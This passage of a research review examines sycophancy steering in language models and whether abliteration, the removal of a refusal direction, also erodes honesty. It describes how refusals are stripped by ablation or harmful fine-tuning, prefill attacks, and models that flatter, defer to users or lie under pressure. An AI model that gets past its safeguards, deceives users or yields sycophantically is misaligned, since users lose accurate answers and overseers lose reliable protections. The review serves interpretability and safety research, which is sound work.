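| Gemma, heads steered | 54.8 | 35.9 | 17.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama, unsteered | 51.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 37.2 |
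| Llama, heads steered | 51.2 | 38.4 | 10.9 | 49.3 |

If the vector only made the models less likely to change their answers, they should have kept more correct answers (second column) and corrected fewer wrong ones (third column). With steering, Llama kept many more correct answers and corrected only slightly fewer wrong ones. Gemma kept more correct answers and also corrected more wrong ones, and these corrections account for more than half of its final gain. Steering these heads therefore seems to do more than reduce deference, although the user in this test expressed doubt without proposing an answer.

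Steering along random directions in the heads left final accuracy at 42.7% in Gemma and 39.0% in Llama. A prompt telling the model to stay truthful raised it to 48.1% and 48.2%, so sycophancy steering clearly beat the prompt only in Gemma. The sycophancy direction overlapped little with truth directions from earlier work. Genadi and colleagues take this as a sign that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure rely on related but distinct mechanisms, but low overlap is weak evidence for this, as the comparisons of truth directions showed.

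Steering the residual stream had little effect in Llama and raised Gemma's final accuracy only to 46.9%, even though a probe on it distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with 99.6% accuracy. Aamir and Bin Adil found a much weaker signal. Their probes, trained on the residual stream just before the second answer and tested on held-out questions, reached a best AUROC of 0.582 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.548 for Llama-3.2-1B. The same method reached an AUROC of 1.000 when detecting whether the user had pushed back, so it could detect a strong signal.

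The difference may come from the text the probes were run on. Genadi and colleagues' examples include the second answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting an apology. Testing a probe on its training data can also create a false signal. In a pilot with 52 examples, Aamir and Bin Adil got an AUROC of 0.81 on the training data, but only 0.53 on questions left out of training.

They had decided in advance to try ablation only if the AUROC reached 0.70. It didn't, so they never intervened. That threshold may have been too strict, because Luikham's directions from the end of the prompt could control lying even though a probe at that position did poorly.

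### Sycophancy in training data

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and coauthors, automated the search for directions that represent character traits. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, the paper used these directions to monitor and steer sycophancy as a single trait. If such a direction measures sycophancy, a developer might also use it to find training examples that would make a model more sycophantic.

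Yang and colleagues scored each training example by averaging the activations over its tokens, subtracting the average for all the training data, and projecting the result onto the sycophancy direction. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses. None came from preference training, in which it learns to favor the better of two responses.

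They did not train models on high- and low-scoring data to test whether the scores predict sycophancy. Their other results are weak evidence that the scores do predict it. OLMo 3 was the only model whose preference data scored higher than its fine-tuning data, and the only one in which preference training raised sycophancy on all three benchmarks. But three models are too few to establish a pattern. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone.

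### Scoring sycophancy steering

| Criterion | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Untested. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed directions, but to test probes and the steering of other behaviors |
| Sufficiency | Good in most models. Adding a vector about doubled sycophancy scores in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but hardly changed OLMo 3's |
| Steady dose response | Mixed. Steady in Vennemeyer and colleagues' main tests, but both directions lowered sycophancy on Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice questions |
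| Few reversals | Up to 4 of 20 prompts moved the wrong way in Yang and colleagues' tests, a milder version of the variation that Tan and colleagues found |
| Transfer | Vectors from multiple-choice opinions affect open-ended answers |
| Few side effects | Poor for general vectors, which also lower agreement with true statements. Better for vectors specific to sycophantic agreement |
| Intact fluency | Good. Coherence stayed within 3 points of normal in all three of Yang and colleagues' models |
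| Advantage over baselines | Clear over random directions, inconsistent over prompts |

Sycophantic praise behaves more like refusal. A model can add or omit praise without using what it knows, and researchers can steer the praise direction with fairly small effects on agreement. Giving in to a mistaken user behaves more like dishonesty, because reducing agreement doesn't by itself restore the model's own answer. Intervening on attention heads also gave the best results on pushback and some of the best results on instructed lying, whereas steering a direction in the residual stream works well for refusal.

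## Does stripping refusal also strip honesty?

Many people use abliterated versions of open-weight models, so it matters in practice whether these models have become less honest as well as less likely to refuse. The answer would also tell us about how models represent honesty. If ablating the refusal direction reliably made models lie, honesty and refusal would probably share some part of the model. Few researchers have tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that measured something related.

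### The drop on TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues found that abliteration barely changed most benchmark scores but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. They point out that some TruthfulQA questions are close to ones that models refuse, since the categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. So abliteration could change a model's answers to these questions without affecting its honesty elsewhere.

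They used the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, which scores TruthfulQA with a multiple-choice measure called MC2. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the test compares the probabilities it gives to a list of true and false answers:

MC2 = (total probability of the true answers) / (total probability of all the listed answers)

Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and two false ones, with 0.25 and 0.20. The score is the total for the true answers, 0.55. If abliteration moves 0.03 from the true answers to the false ones, the score falls by 3 points, to 0.52, but the same answer may still be the most probable. An average drop of 3 points could come from a slight shift on every question or from a complete reversal on a few.

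A model's TruthfulQA score can fall because the model has lost knowledge, become less cautious about popular claims, or started to say things it doesn't believe. The steady scores on other benchmarks make a large loss of knowledge unlikely. Lying is also unlikely, because the questions give the model no reason to lie. Reduced caution fits best, partly because TruthfulQA counts some noncommittal answers, such as "I have no comment", as true, and a model less inclined to refuse would presumably give those answers lower probability.

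At least part of the drop in TruthfulQA scores seems to depend on which direction researchers remove, since removing the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimization lowered scores less.

Arditi and colleagues also asked an abliterated Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, and it corrected the premise. A less cautious model might have gone along with the user. This is only one answer, about a very famous falsehood, but it shows that a model can lose most of its refusals and still contradict a user.

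### Admitting ignorance

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, "I don't know" is an honest response, and it looks a lot like a refusal. If one direction controlled both kinds of response, removing refusals would also make the model present guesses as facts.

In *Two Refusals or One?* (ICML 2026 workshop), Aaliyan tested whether removing refusal also removes admissions of ignorance in Llama-3.1-8B. Aaliyan used difference-in-means to find one direction for refusing harmful requests and another for admitting ignorance. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. The strongest ablation of the first direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. Admissions of ignorance rose from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance.

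This is the most direct evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep one form of honesty. Admitting ignorance also seems harder to remove than refusal. A linear probe at one layer classified new examples of it perfectly, but ablating its direction had only a weak effect. The rate of admissions is an incomplete measure of honesty, however, because a model that said "I don't know" to every question would score 100%. A full test also needs questions the model can answer.

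Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion with Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of prompts that differ by a phrase or two. For ignorance, they replaced a real name with an invented one, so a question about *Pride and Prejudice* might become one about a novel that doesn't exist. For safety, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one. Subtracting the safety direction changed both how often the model admitted ignorance and how often it refused harmful requests, while random vectors had no effect.

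In one case, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model didn't recall any such character. The steered model named an invented actress. Its written reasoning described Susie Trenton as one of the main characters, so the model may have believed its own answer. If so, the steering made it hallucinate rather than lie.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The safety and ignorance directions that worked best for Itai and colleagues had a cosine similarity of 0.19, about the same as the highest value in Aaliyan's Llama results. But Aaliyan ablated the safety direction, while Itai and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of it. Suppose a question about an invented novel has a projection of 2 on the safety direction, and the two directions have a similarity of 0.19. The interventions then change the projection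 on the ignorance direction by different amounts:

ablation: 2 × 0.19 = 0.38

subtraction at strength 16: 16 × 0.19 = 3.04

Their main results use strength 16. A subtraction this large could suppress admissions of ignorance even if the safety direction normally plays no part in them. Abliteration has the same effect as ablation, so Aaliyan's result is the better guide to what happens in an abliterated model. But the models differ too, and nobody seems to have run both interventions on the same model.

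Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap. They filled templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" with two kinds of target. If the target didn't exist, the model should say it can't help, and if it was real but sensitive, the model should refuse for safety reasons. Each kind of question had a similar counterpart that the model should answer. In three chat models and fine-tuned versions of them, the similarity between the knowledge and safety refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

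The templates may explain much of the difference. A request for a nonexistent person's phone number could look like an invasion of privacy as well as a question with no answer, which is not true of a question about who wrote a novel. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a component midway between the two. This adds no new evidence, because it follows from the cosine similarity c:

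projection = √((1 + c) / 2)

With c = 0.70, the projection is 0.92. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71.

The overlap was also uneven. Probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge examples with 80% to 86% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge refusals classified the safety examples with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more, but the researchers did not remove either, so they did not test whether abliteration would stop both kinds of refusal.

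Joad and colleagues ran a similar removal test on Gemma-2-9B. Removing a single direction eliminated nearly all safety refusals and a quarter of refusals of requests that the model couldn't carry out or understand. Some of those requests were incomplete or impossible to answer, so abliteration may make a model less likely to indicate when a request has these problems.

### Claiming someone else's words

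Attackers sometimes get a model to comply by writing the beginning of its reply, which is called prefilling. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examined whether models can tell when this has happened. The researchers asked models about their intention behind a reply and measured how much more often the models claimed their own replies than prefilled ones.

Ablating the refusal direction in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters reduced this gap to nearly zero. The effect was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap fell to 2.4 percentage points, while ablating random directions left it at an average of 17.6 points, close to its original level. In the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, ablating random directions also narrowed the gap, but less than ablating the refusal direction did. MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of normal in every model,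 so general damage is unlikely to explain the results.

Some of the ablated models claimed more often to have intended text that someone else had written. This could be a loss of honesty, but ablation also changes what a model would have written. In the four models that claimed more of the prefilled replies, ablation also made the attacks substantially more successful. A model that no longer objects to a harmful request might have started its reply in much the same way, which would make its claim closer to the truth. The original model may also have recognized that the prefills weren't its own only because it would have refused.

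Prefilling harmless text would be a better test of honesty. Researchers could choose a subject the model never refuses to discuss, insert an answer that the model is very unlikely to give, and ask the model whether it meant to say that. If ablation still closed the gap, the loss of refusals would not explain the result.

### Less doubt about the stock market

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects in a task the models never refused. Two ordinary models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, and abliterated versions of both predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall each week. Each model made five predictions per stock each week for 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. For each prediction, the models saw the same analysts' reports and debate transcript, and each model stated its confidence and wrote one sentence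 arguing against its own decision.

The table gives the change after abliteration. "Preregistered" means that Fafuła made the prediction before collecting the data:

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 | Exploratory |
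| Concessive words, such as "although", per 100 | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
| Length of self-criticism, in words | +4.0 | +7.4 | Exploratory |

The extra optimism is the most secure finding. It appeared both in weeks when the market fell and when it rose, so the rising market of that period doesn't explain it. The result for uncertainty words is less secure because Fafuła fixed the list of words only after the models had run, not in advance as planned. Another preregistered hypothesis, that abliterated models would make fewer low-confidence predictions, failed because almost none of the models' predictions fell below the chosen threshold.

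Fafuła argues that abliteration doesn't simply make models speak more freely, because confidence rose in Qwen but fell in Gemma. However, Gemma's average change was tiny, and much smaller than Qwen's. The share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or below did rise from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

None of these measures tests honesty, because Fafuła did not establish what the models believed. Abliteration did make Qwen less well calibrated. None of the models predicted the market better than a coin flip, so well-calibrated confidence would be about 0.5. Qwen's confidence was already well above that, and abliteration raised it further. If a model really has become more confident, it is still honest when it reports that confidence. But all four models were equally consistent when asked for the same prediction several times, so abliteration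 seems to have changed how they described their doubt more than how decisively they acted.

It is also uncertain how much of this comes from removing refusal. The same outside developer made both abliterated models, and the exact procedure is not fully public. Fafuła, an independent researcher, did not compare them with models that had received an unrelated edit of the same size. Small differences in how a model is run can also affect the results. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its system prompt, so Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it. The results also come from a single task in Polish, with the models playing one role.

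### What MASK would measure in an abliterated model

MASK is the obvious next test because it checks a model's answers against the model's own beliefs. A literature search found no MASK score for a model with its refusal direction removed, though someone may have published one.

Such a score would need careful interpretation, because MASK includes requests that a model might refuse. Góral and colleagues list six kinds of pressure in MASK, including requests to produce disinformation and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. A model that refuses such a request doesn't lie. If abliteration makes it comply, MASK may record a new lie, but the change is in the model's willingness to do the task. The same model might still answer honestly when a user sincerely asks it for the facts.

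Abliteration could also make a model more honest. Some lies may be substitutes for refusals, such as Claude's wrong answers in Anthropic's harm-pressure setting and Llama 3.3 70B's false claims that it doesn't know the answers to hazardous questions. A model that no longer refuses might tell fewer of these lies.

Abliteration could increase both lies and honest answers, and an average could hide this. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 items, tells the truth on 40 and refuses or evades the other 20. After abliteration, 12 of those 20 become lies and 8 become honest answers. Lies rise from 40% to 52% of items, and honest answers rise from 40% to 48%. Researchers should therefore report both figures, as Ren and colleagues do. In their tests of unedited models, no model shown gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time.

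The questions about known facts and about facts given in the prompt would be the most informative, because they pressure the model to misstate something specific. Even on these questions, researchers should count refusals separately. If a model neither refused nor lied before abliteration but contradicted its beliefs afterwards, and ablating random directions did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that removing refusal had damaged its honesty.

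### Fine-tuning away refusal

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, but it isn't limited to changing one direction. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Xianjun Yang and coauthors undid the safety training of chat models by fine-tuning them on a small set of harmful examples. Arditi and colleagues note that this fine-tuning also lowered TruthfulQA scores. The similar drop from two quite different methods suggests that some of it comes from losing refusals and not from ablation itself. But a lower TruthfulQA score is no better evidence of lying here than it was for abliteration.

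Fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice lowered its score on MASK, a more suitable test of honesty. This suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show that losing refusals makes a model lie. The training examples showed an assistant giving users bad advice, so they may have directly taught the model to mislead people.

Other fine-tuning seems to change behavior without changing the judgment behind it. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal harm signal stayed the same in models that had learned to accept harmful requests. A similar experiment on honesty would test whether fine-tuned models still represent statements as true or false in the same way, and whether they still report those judgments when they have a reason not to.

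Safety training and training to admit ignorance can also interfere with each other. Son and colleagues gave three models both kinds of training. When the models first learned to decline questions they couldn't answer and then had safety training, they kept their general ability and the accuracy of their answers, but both fell substantially when the order was reversed. So a developer who retrains one of these behaviors can't assume the other will stay the same, even if ablation can remove safety refusals without removing admissions of ignorance, as it did in Aaliyan's Llama experiment.
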